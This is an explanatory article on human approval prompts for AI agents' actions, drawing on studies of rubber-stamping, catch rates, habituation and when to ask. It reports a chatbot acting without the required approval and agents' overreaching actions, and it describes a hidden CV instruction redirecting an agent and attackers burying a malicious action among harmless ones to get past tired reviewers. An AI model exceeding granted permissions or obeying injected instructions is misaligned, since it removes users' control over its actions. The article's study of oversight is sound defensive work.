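# Human approval of AI agent actions: avoiding the rubber stamp, showing consequences and escalating to the right person

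## What happens when an AI agent asks for approval

Human approval of agent actions is a safety practice in which a person allows or refuses an operation before an AI agent carries it out. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser, an email account or a payment service. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as working in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. The loop continues until the agent finishes the task or needs something from a person, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits.

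Many of the people who answer these requests are software developers. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of developers reported using agents, as did 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026 (both figures cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

Asking a person for approval before an AI agent deletes records, moves money, sends data or grants access is meant to prevent harmful actions, but people approve nearly every request. Users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to a figure cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). A high approval rate proves little on its own, since most requests may be harmless, but it raises the question of whether the same person would have stopped a harmful one.

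### From a proposed action to a click

A language model only produces text, so it cannot delete a file or send an email itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how a program carries out these actions for it. The program sends the model the user's message, a list of available tools and the input format for each. The model replies with a tool call, which specifies one concrete operation by naming a tool and its arguments, such as the shell tool and a command to run in it. The program runs the operation and returns the output. The model then replies again, perhaps with another tool call, and the loop normally ends when it replies without one.

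The harness is the program around the model. One of the harness's functions, according to Liu (2026) in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, is to mediate between what the model outputs and what happens outside it. After the model proposes a tool call, the harness can run it, block it, or hold it and show someone an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse the action before it runs. The person who answers is the approver.

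Claude Code can approve or block an agent's action before anyone sees a prompt. Anthropic documents six checks for developers who build on it. Hooks, small programs that the operator installs, run first and can block the action. Next come rules that deny an action, then rules that force a question. The session's permission mode, a general setting, can approve the action at the fourth check, and rules that allow it can do so at the fifth. The last check is the application's own approval function, which can ask a person. If an earlier check approves an action, it never reaches this function, so whoever answers the prompts sees only some of the agent's actions.

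The prompt is short. Anthropic's example for a shell command contains a description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, a line stating that the command requires approval, and four options. The approver can refuse the command or accept it once. The other two options accept it and also reduce later prompts, either by stopping further questions about commands of that form or by switching to a mode in which a model reviews later actions.

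A constructed example will serve from here on. An online shop gives an agent the task of removing inactive customer accounts. After some work the agent proposes a tool call, and the harness asks a developer to approve this:

`python3 cleanup.py --env prod`

The command's first word starts the Python programming language, the second names a file of code, and the rest, by convention, selects production, the live system that customers use. The developer can allow or refuse the command. The screen doesn't show which accounts the code treats as inactive, how many there are, or what the code does to them.

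*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents working on files and finds uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. One of its examples is the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

### The usual arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to ask for approval before every action, though few products do this. According to Anthropic, the harness in Claude Code's Manual mode stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, while commands that only read files generally run without approval.

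A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a class of actions. According to Anthropic, when an approver tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, the harness normally saves a rule that also covers future sessions in the same code repository, so one click by a tired approver can decide many later cases. These rules match the wording of a command, so one that refuses commands beginning with `git push`, which uploads code, does not match the same upload written as `git -C . push`. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, bases its rule for file edits on location instead. Its agents edit files freely inside the user's project directories but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the agents' own permissions. They also need the user's confirmation each time they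 submit a scientific workflow.

A sandbox limits what an action can reach once it runs, whoever approved it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports the company's argument that containment should rely mainly on fixed limits on files, network and execution, rather than on prompts and the model's own safeguards alone. Such limits work well for an agent that tests code on a copy, but they protect the shop less because its task requires access to the live system. A related technique, staging, keeps an action's changes separate from the real system until someone commits them.

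An automated reviewer is a model or program that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code use one by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so a person who wants to answer the approval prompts has to opt in.

An agent can also ask for approval of its whole plan at the start. Anthropic introduced such a mode because users sometimes tune out when a task requires dozens of prompts, and because it found that people most want to judge the overall strategy. However, users may then not see the actual operations they are approving. A developer at the shop could approve a sensible plan to remove inactive accounts without ever seeing the command that carries it out.

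The last arrangement has no prompts, and it takes two forms. In the first, which users call "YOLO mode", nearly every call runs automatically. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involve this kind of automatic approval, which people accept because the alternative is hundreds of prompts per session. In the second form, the harness refuses every call that would have needed a prompt. This suits unattended work when someone can list beforehand what the job requires.

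Products also differ in how the approver can respond. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back so that a person can change the arguments first. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the approver approve, edit or reject a tool call. OpenAI designed its browser agent Operator to ask for confirmation before consequential actions, require the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and decline some high-risk tasks.

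### Research proposals and commercial products

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares what researchers propose with what companies sell. It covers 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that handle permissions for individual users, whereas many others apply one policy to everybody. For each system, it records how the user states a policy, how the system turns that policy into internal rules, and how it enforces them.

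Twelve of the 21 systems are designed to save the user effort, for instance by accepting policies in ordinary language or by having a model predict the right policy from the task. Eleven ground their policies in formal methods. Twelve enforce them deterministically, by which Michael and Roesner mean that the verdict isn't left to an AI model. No system does all three fully. Only three prompt the user for a decision while the agent works, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission afterwards.

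Commercial products tend instead to prompt the user. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five agents from two companies: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Starting from clean set-ups, they granted permissions where they could, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder, and gave the agent a task that needed them. They repeated the task under each setting, and again after revoking the permission. Four of the five relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

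Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot could act without approval even when the user's setting required it. The chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to the company. They infer that a model was reviewing actions behind the setting. When they asked the chatbot why, it said it had inferred permission from their request, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the mechanism.

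Creating an unsent draft without asking is a minor matter, but the case is serious because, according to the label, users would decide, and sometimes they did not. They could rule out the hidden review only by blocking the tool entirely. Codex did better because its automated reviewer had a visible switch that was off by default, although the switch covered every tool in the session at once. Michael and Roesner could not inspect the closed products, and the details may already be out of date because the products change quickly. They object more broadly that users had to choose between a flood of prompts and a reviewer they could barely see or control.

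### Three jobs for one click

An approval can catch an error, authorise an action, or establish who is responsible for the result. One click often has to do all three, although each has different requirements.

An approver needs attention and knowledge to catch errors, including overreach, an action that goes beyond the task the user gave. Performance is measured by the catch rate, the share of harmful requests the approver refuses, and by the number of false refusals, harmless requests the approver refuses. Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not always review its actions carefully. In a survey of 203 developers, Wu and colleagues found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference too small to be statistically significant.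 The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but the result makes sense because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code the developer later reads.

To authorise an action, a person needs the power to permit it, however good they are at catching errors. For example, a shop manager must sign off a large refund even when the clerk has made no mistake, because the clerk may not give away that much money alone.

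Establishing who is accountable for the result requires a record that ties the action to a person. *PegasusAI Studio* distinguishes identity, which links an agent's actions to a user, from authorisation, which determines which actions the agent may take alone. Records are often missing. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers reported logging or auditing agent actions.

A rubber stamp is an approval given without a judgement that could have led to refusal. It is the worst case of an approval doing some of these jobs but not others. Suppose the shop's developer clicks "allow" out of habit. The command runs, and any log shows the developer's name. The developer is now answerable for the command, although nobody judged whether it should run.

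### When an approval is a decision

An approval is a decision only if the approver can see the action's effects, is able to judge them, has the right to decide about them, and can refuse without serious consequences. These conditions matter when someone would mind the effects. If the worst outcome of running a test suite is a wasted minute, approving it carelessly does little harm, and the prompt may be unnecessary.

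The shop's prompt fails the first condition because it shows the command but not the code in a file and the records in a database that determine its effects. The developer needs an effect preview, a statement of the action's effects produced before they become final. The preview can't rely on the agent's own account, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will describe the wrong action without intending to mislead.

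Seeing an action's effects is not enough for someone who lacks the time or knowledge to weigh them. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% reported skimming them, and 20.6% reported approving by default. Respondents probably overstated how careful they were. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none.

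A decision owner is the person entitled to decide about an effect and answerable for it. This may not be the person with the technical access to approve it. The shop's developer may hold the password to the customer database but have no right to decide which customers the shop keeps. Getting the question to the decision owner takes an escalation, in which the agent or a first approver passes the decision to someone else. Research has largely neglected cases where several users have different rights. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only GuardAgent addresses the possibility of a malicious user among several.

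Refusing an action can slow the approver down, partly because of how the interface works. According to Anthropic, a refusal with a comment in Claude Code sends the agent a reason and lets it continue, while a refusal without one in the main conversation stops the agent's turn. The approver must therefore type a comment or let the work stop, whereas approving takes one keystroke. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. They recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out an entire approach. Without that distinction, the shop's developer could refuse the cleanup script and soon face another prompt for a different command with the same effect.

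## How often approvers catch a dangerous request, and how sure they feel

Measuring how often approvers catch harmful requests requires requests already known to be harmful. Logs of ordinary use show how approvers answered, but not which requests were harmful. The most direct measurement for a coding agent comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which announced that the company's automated reviewer was now the default on most individual and team plans.

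### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research firm recorded the tester's answer. This was a planted request, meaning a harmful-looking request inserted as a test, and the command could not run even if the tester approved it.

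Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Chance would move that figure by only about two percentage points either way. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other cells in the table below are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
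|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer wrongly allowed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Testers also blocked dangerous commands less often later in a session. They blocked about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level.

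### From paid testers to working developers

The testers didn't own the code, and the environment existed only for the study, so a tester who thought nothing on the screen was real had little reason to refuse a deletion. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the danger was visible in the command itself, so they didn't have to open a script to find it. The 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often the shop's developer would refuse a visible threat to the shop's own database, but it is better evidence that people can answer a prompt without taking in what it shows.

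The fall from 17% to 5% needs more caution because each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tire. Anthropic doesn't state whether it randomised the command's position. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, who would probably have missed more at any point in the session.

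Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the figures to justify a change to its product. It doesn't list the commands or report how often the reviewer refused harmless prompts in the same sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the reviewer wrongly refused 0.4% of ordinary internal traffic and missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions. It calls the switch "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. That is compatible with the August result if few approvers are careful.

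People do better when deciding is their whole task. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel and were told to answer carefully. Those who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 cases of overreach (40%), whereas Anthropic's testers let through 86% of dangerous commands. The kinds of action also differed, so attention alone can't explain the gap.

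Anthropic compared manual approval with an automated reviewer in real work, where users did have a stake. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was serious enough to damage a production system, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, a model did the grading, and flagged sessions are not typical. The comparison confirms that serious harm gets past manual approval outside the laboratory, but it can't show what share of dangerous requests approvers catch.

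### What approval rates leave open

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes.

An approval rate like this doesn't show how many harmful requests approvers catch. Suppose an approver answers 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful, and refuses 30. The approval rate is 97% whether those 30 refusals include all 5 harmful requests or none of them. The contrast with plans is only suggestive, because people also commonly reject plans to ask for a different approach, and disappointing plans are presumably much more common than dangerous commands. The evidence that people overlook danger therefore comes from the planted commands and older experiments, with the usage data as background.

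Usage data are more informative about how many decisions people have stopped making. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. About 62% had at some time switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

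A rule that allows `python3`, perhaps written months earlier to run some tests, would let the shop's cleanup command run without a prompt. Anthropic's reviewer suspends such broad rules while it is active, but they apply again when the user returns to manual approval.

### Why people stop looking

Habituation means responding less to something after encountering it repeatedly. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, looked for it by showing twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording, and buttons that stressed a free choice, made people less likely to consent. Users accepted a dialog more blindly the more it resembled a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that having to accept licence agreements to install software had trained people to accept whatever looked similar.

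In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings substantially less as time went on. The decline was much slower among users whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

The habit also carries over from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports an online experiment in which people who had grown used to a frequent non-security notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to heed it. The experimenters attribute the effect to generalisation and rule out fatigue. If that holds for approval prompts, Anthropic's phrase "approval fatigue" is slightly misleading, because rest would not fix the problem. A well-rested developer at the shop who has approved `npm test` forty times could still overlook the cleanup command, because it appears in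 the same box with the same buttons.

People also miss things because those things are rare. Wolfe and colleagues first measured this in visual search, where misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the radiologists' normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained present in only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in practice.

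Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the rarity of cancer. Still, the radiologists did worse when they believed that real patients depended on them, which is evidence against the idea that people miss rare dangers only when they have no stake. But motivation does help. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people who cared about the task showed less of the effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although rarity influenced performance more than reward did. So the shop's developer would probably catch more than Anthropic's testers, but would still miss some. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that airport screeners miss rare targets too, and that attempts to reduce the effect have often failed.

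There is some dispute about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. The usual explanation is that people who seldom see a target want more evidence before reporting one, and give up the search sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the misses to lapses of attention. Its 60 participants looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, and after one in four displays they had to report whether their mind had been on the search. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare.

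Rarity alone can't explain why people approve dangerous requests, though. When 1 in 100 cases had cancer, the radiologists still caught 70% of the cancers, about five times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The radiologists' job was to look for cancer, whereas the testers had come to code and the prompts interrupted them.

An approver also judges requests from a source that is usually right. People monitor automation less when it is reliable, and defer to it instead of seeking their own evidence, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey and older experiments cited in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's own experiment, 36 people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that passed the checks supplied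 with the task in two, and visibly failed those checks in the other two.

A visible failure made people more alert, perhaps briefly. When a task with a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants found and fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent got one task right in between, they did so in 1 of 11. One success may have been enough to restore their trust. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants also did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before it.

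Time pressure has the weakest support of these causes, though practitioners readily mention it. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. People Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment gave similar accounts. Neither team tested how deadlines affect the catch rate, so the size of the effect is unknown.

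### What practitioners go by

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 respondents, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Fewer described looking at particular details, with 31.8% checking which file the request names and 25.2% focusing on the command or the title.

Willingness to grant access also depends on context. Of the respondents, 82.2% are more willing in an isolated environment and 81.3% when the request has clear limits, while 67.3% are less willing when the request doesn't fit the task. But 61.7% say they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% say they would never give it administrator rights.

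These shortcuts are sensible, but they rely on what a request looks like. The shop's cleanup command doesn't mention deletion or request new privileges. The developer expects it because the task is to remove accounts, and only the word `prod` might make them pause. One interviewee had run into this problem when they approved an action and the agent did something different from what they expected.

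A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first, but similar requests kept coming and "after that, I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A tool that learned from this interviewee's clicks would learn to approve requests similar to those the interviewee no longer reads.

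Of the 107 respondents, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% reported reading requests carefully. At least 24 people therefore said they pay close attention without reporting that they read carefully. They may mean that they watch for alarming words, or they may overestimate how careful they are.

### Why experience doesn't correct the mistake

People usually find out that they are bad at something by failing at it, but approvers rarely fail because few requests are harmful. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 5 of them harmful, someone who approves every request without reading it is right 99.5% of the time. Someone who catches harmful requests at the same rate as Anthropic's testers and never refuses a safe one would let through four of the five on average, and would be right about 99.6% of the time. The approver would barely notice the difference.

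Careful work can even look worse. Suppose a colleague reads everything, catches all 5 harmful requests, and wrongly refuses 3% of the harmless ones. That makes about 30 false refusals, so the colleague is right on only 970 of 1,000 requests. These errors shouldn't count equally, because a false refusal may waste a minute, while a wrong approval may lose the shop its customer records. But the colleague and everyone nearby will notice the false refusals, since each one holds up the work.

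If 0.5% of requests are harmful and they turn up at random, 78% of days with 50 prompts contain none (0.995^50). An approver can click through several days in a row without meeting one and reasonably conclude that clicking through is safe. When a harmful action does run, the damage may surface weeks later, for example when a customer can't log in, and nobody may connect it with the approval. An approver who refuses a request usually never learns what it would have done.

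The rate of 5 in 1,000 is an assumption, and real rates will vary with the agent and the task. As agents improve and the rate falls, the problem gets worse, because someone who approves everything is right more often and has less reason to doubt their decisions.

### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people can tell when they have missed something. They separate three things that are usually all called "oversight". Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check it, such as reading the code, running it on their own examples or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

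Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they failed (79%), they had rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence barely differed between resolved and unresolved defects, and it varied little with the difficulty of the task. In a task about merging class times, the agent's code wrongly joined back-to-back classes. Only 1 of the 12 participants found this defect, and the group's average confidence was 4.08. In a billing task, 9 of 12 found the defect, and average confidence was 4.50.

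The instructions warned participants that the required checks covered only basic functions, and in 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done something beyond running those checks. But these extra steps often couldn't have revealed the defect. In the billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

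In 40 cases participants examined a risk that arose from the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35 they looked at the evidence but didn't understand what it meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26, and two more fixes happened in other ways. An observer would have seen participants checking the agent's work in nearly every case.

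Eye-tracking glasses did not reliably distinguish participants who caught a defect from those who missed it. Across all the cases, those who resolved a defect shifted their gaze less often, but this pattern did not hold among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch were no more useful for this. Time was a better guide, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent inspecting it.

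People had some sense of their own effort. When participants rated themselves as more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and run the code more often, and were more likely to have caught the defect. So it may be useful to ask someone "did you check this more closely than usual?" rather than "are you sure it's right?", which reveals very little.

Unlike confidence, feedback seems to have helped participants resolve silent defects. Halfway through, they saw how their first three solutions had performed. They resolved 51% of silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first, though practice may explain part of the rise. Their confidence went from 4.17 to 4.09, which was not a statistically significant change. Approvers responding to a prompt normally get no feedback of this kind.

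These tasks differ from an approval prompt, mostly in ways that make errors easier to catch. Participants had the finished code, could run it, and took several minutes over it, while the shop's developer has only one line and a row of buttons. On the other hand, a silent programming error is harder to see than a plainly destructive command, and at least one participant put in less effort because the tasks felt low in stakes. The 39% therefore can't be used as a catch rate for approval prompts. The finding about confidence is more likely to apply to them, because it concerns how people judge their own checking.

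*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between confidence and detection in an experiment on deception. The 303 participants each used agents for three everyday or professional tasks, such as answering email or choosing a job candidate. In every task, an attack had corrupted the agent. In the hiring task, for example, a hidden instruction in a CV changed the agent's ranking of the candidates. Beforehand, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI. Among those who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% later reported something unusual or answered "unsure", and 2.7% could describe what had happened.

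Participants' confidence beforehand did not predict whether they noticed attacks. More confident participants noticed 8.0% of attacks and less confident ones 8.9%, a difference well within chance. Self-reported stress made no significant difference either. This is some evidence that pressure did not cause the missed attacks, although feeling stressed is not the same as having a deadline.

Technical training gave no clear protection. IT professionals noticed slightly less often than other participants (6.8% against 9.6%). Li and colleagues emphasize this difference but report no significance test for it. Among Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, by contrast, advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%. These results need not conflict, because skill in Python helps a person find a fault in Python code but may do little to make them suspect the agent that wrote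 it.

Li and colleagues' exact rates and their comparison between warnings are uncertain. They describe three groups of about 100 people, each with a different kind of warning, but their results give the group sizes as 183, 60 and 60. They also count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, which suggests that the 8.6% figure is a share of tasks, not people. Noticing something odd when asked afterwards is also not the same as refusing an action. However, these problems give no reason to think that confident people noticed more.

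People who missed an attack often became more trusting, especially in the groups that had seen repeated reminders or alerts. One IT professional who had noticed nothing wrong wrote that the security alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

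## Choosing which actions a person should be asked about

Approvers miss most of the dangerous requests they see, and they seem to miss more as the prompts pile up. An extra approval prompt therefore does less good than its designer expects, and it also seems to make approvers more likely to miss dangerous requests in later prompts. This effect can be easy to overlook because each prompt seems to take a few seconds at most.

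### A rule for asking

Suppose an action has a probability *p* of doing harm, and the harm would cost an amount *L*. If the harness runs the action without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks first, the approver refuses a harmful request with probability *c*, the catch rate. The expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, but the question has a cost of its own, *q*. Asking is worthwhile when it prevents more loss than it causes:

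*p* × *c* × *L* > *q*

The loss *q* from asking includes the approver's time, the delay to the work and the occasional false refusal. If one more prompt reduces the approver's attention and makes them slightly less likely to catch later harmful requests, *q* also includes the extra loss expected from all of those requests. This part is easy to overlook because the mistakes happen on later requests.

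Some invented figures for the shop show how the rule works. Suppose the cleanup script has a 2% chance of deleting the wrong accounts, which would cost $50,000. Running it without asking has an expected loss of $1,000. An approver who catches 14% of harmful requests reduces that loss by $140, far more than one prompt costs, so the harness should ask. For `npm test`, with perhaps a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1,000 loss, the same approver saves about a seventh of a cent, which is less than the cost of the time spent looking at the prompt.

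The rule considers only whether to ask. Even with the prompt, the shop still expects to lose $860, so it should also look for ways to limit the damage or raise the catch rate. If the approver can't tell a bad request from a good one, *c* is zero and the prompt is useless, however dangerous the action seems.

Weighing an interruption against its expected benefit goes back at least to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Its example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and helped to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. Acting is better than not acting when that probability is above a threshold, which rises with the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it. Horvitz also took into account the harm of "potentially bothering a user needlessly". LookOut could rely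 on its users' answers because they knew whether they wanted to see their calendar. An approver's answer is often less reliable, so the rule for approvals also needs a catch rate.

### Ten prompts or a hundred

An approver's attention matters most when someone sets a policy for a whole day's work. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions a day that could do harm. Under one policy, the approver reviews only the ten riskiest, which carry 80% of the danger, and catches 17% of the harmful requests among them. This stops 13.6% of the danger (0.80 × 0.17). Under another policy, the approver reviews all 100, but the catch rate drops to 5%, so only 5% of the danger is stopped (1.00 × 0.05).

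The two catch rates come from the early and late prompts in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. The result equals that experiment's overall catch rate by coincidence.

The comparison is a little unfair to the longer list, because the approver would be more alert for the early prompts. If the catch rate were 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for the rest, with the danger spread evenly, an approver would stop 11% of the danger across all 100. Asking about only ten actions would then stop more only if those ten covered at least 65% of the danger. Ten chosen at random would cover 10% of it, and the approver would stop 1.7%, which is worse than asking about everything. Asking less helps only if someone can tell beforehand which actions are dangerous. Even then, the ten-prompt policy in this example lets 86% of the danger through.

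Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the same trade-off with a reviewer who tires. The reviewer's reliability *r* depends on the number of requests already reviewed, *n*, and on a capacity, *C*:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous request in the first 25 reviews. The share caught then falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%.

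Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, having labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. A language model scored each action's risk, and the simulation sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. Varying the threshold gave these results:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through when asking about everything |
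|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures were calculated from a formula rather than measured in people. Turan acknowledges that the harm from asking too much follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that real reviewers make mistakes even when rested. The actions in the test set are also far more dangerous than those in ordinary work, which is why the best policy still asks about most of them.

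The result also depends on the risk scores, because the benefit comes from skipping actions that are probably safe. Reliability in the model never falls below 20%, so each extra question catches some dangerous actions on average, and skipping questions at random would make things worse.

An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a policy that asked about 88% of routine actions let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that asked about 26% of them stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions, then began to fail too. Asking about fewer actions therefore delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

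Estimating the chance of harm is harder than the formula makes it look. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles. It called 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer and 45 safe as a cautious one. Human reviewers might differ more or less than this, but an organisation that applies the rule must decide whose tolerance for risk to use.

### Checking the work partway through

A harness can also stop the agent at intervals so that a person can check everything it has done since the last stop. Zhou, Roy and colleagues worked out where to put these stops in *When Should Users Check?* (2026). They first watched eight people use three commercial agents and found a common pattern. People confirm whether the result looks right. If it doesn't, they diagnose the problem by going through the steps from the beginning, correct the first wrong step, and wait while the agent redoes the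 rest.

Their model uses the time each of these stages takes and the probability that each step goes right. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the stops that minimise the expected total time. Stopping more often adds time for confirmation but shortens the search for an error and leaves less work to redo. If each step of a ten-step task has a 90% chance of success, the whole task goes right only about 35% of the time, so a single check at the end often comes after something has gone wrong. In one five-step example where the early steps are the least reliable, once the user has verified the first step, the algorithm schedules stops after the second and third, then lets the last two run together.

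Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task both with the model's stops and with one check at the end. The stops reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. The stops saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

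The model assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that people who check always notice an error (a catch rate of 100% in the rule for asking), and that everything before a successful check is correct. But participants failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials in the preliminary study. Some of these cases were ambiguous, such as a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links. A missed error does extra damage under this scheme because the next search starts after the last "verified" step and skips the error.

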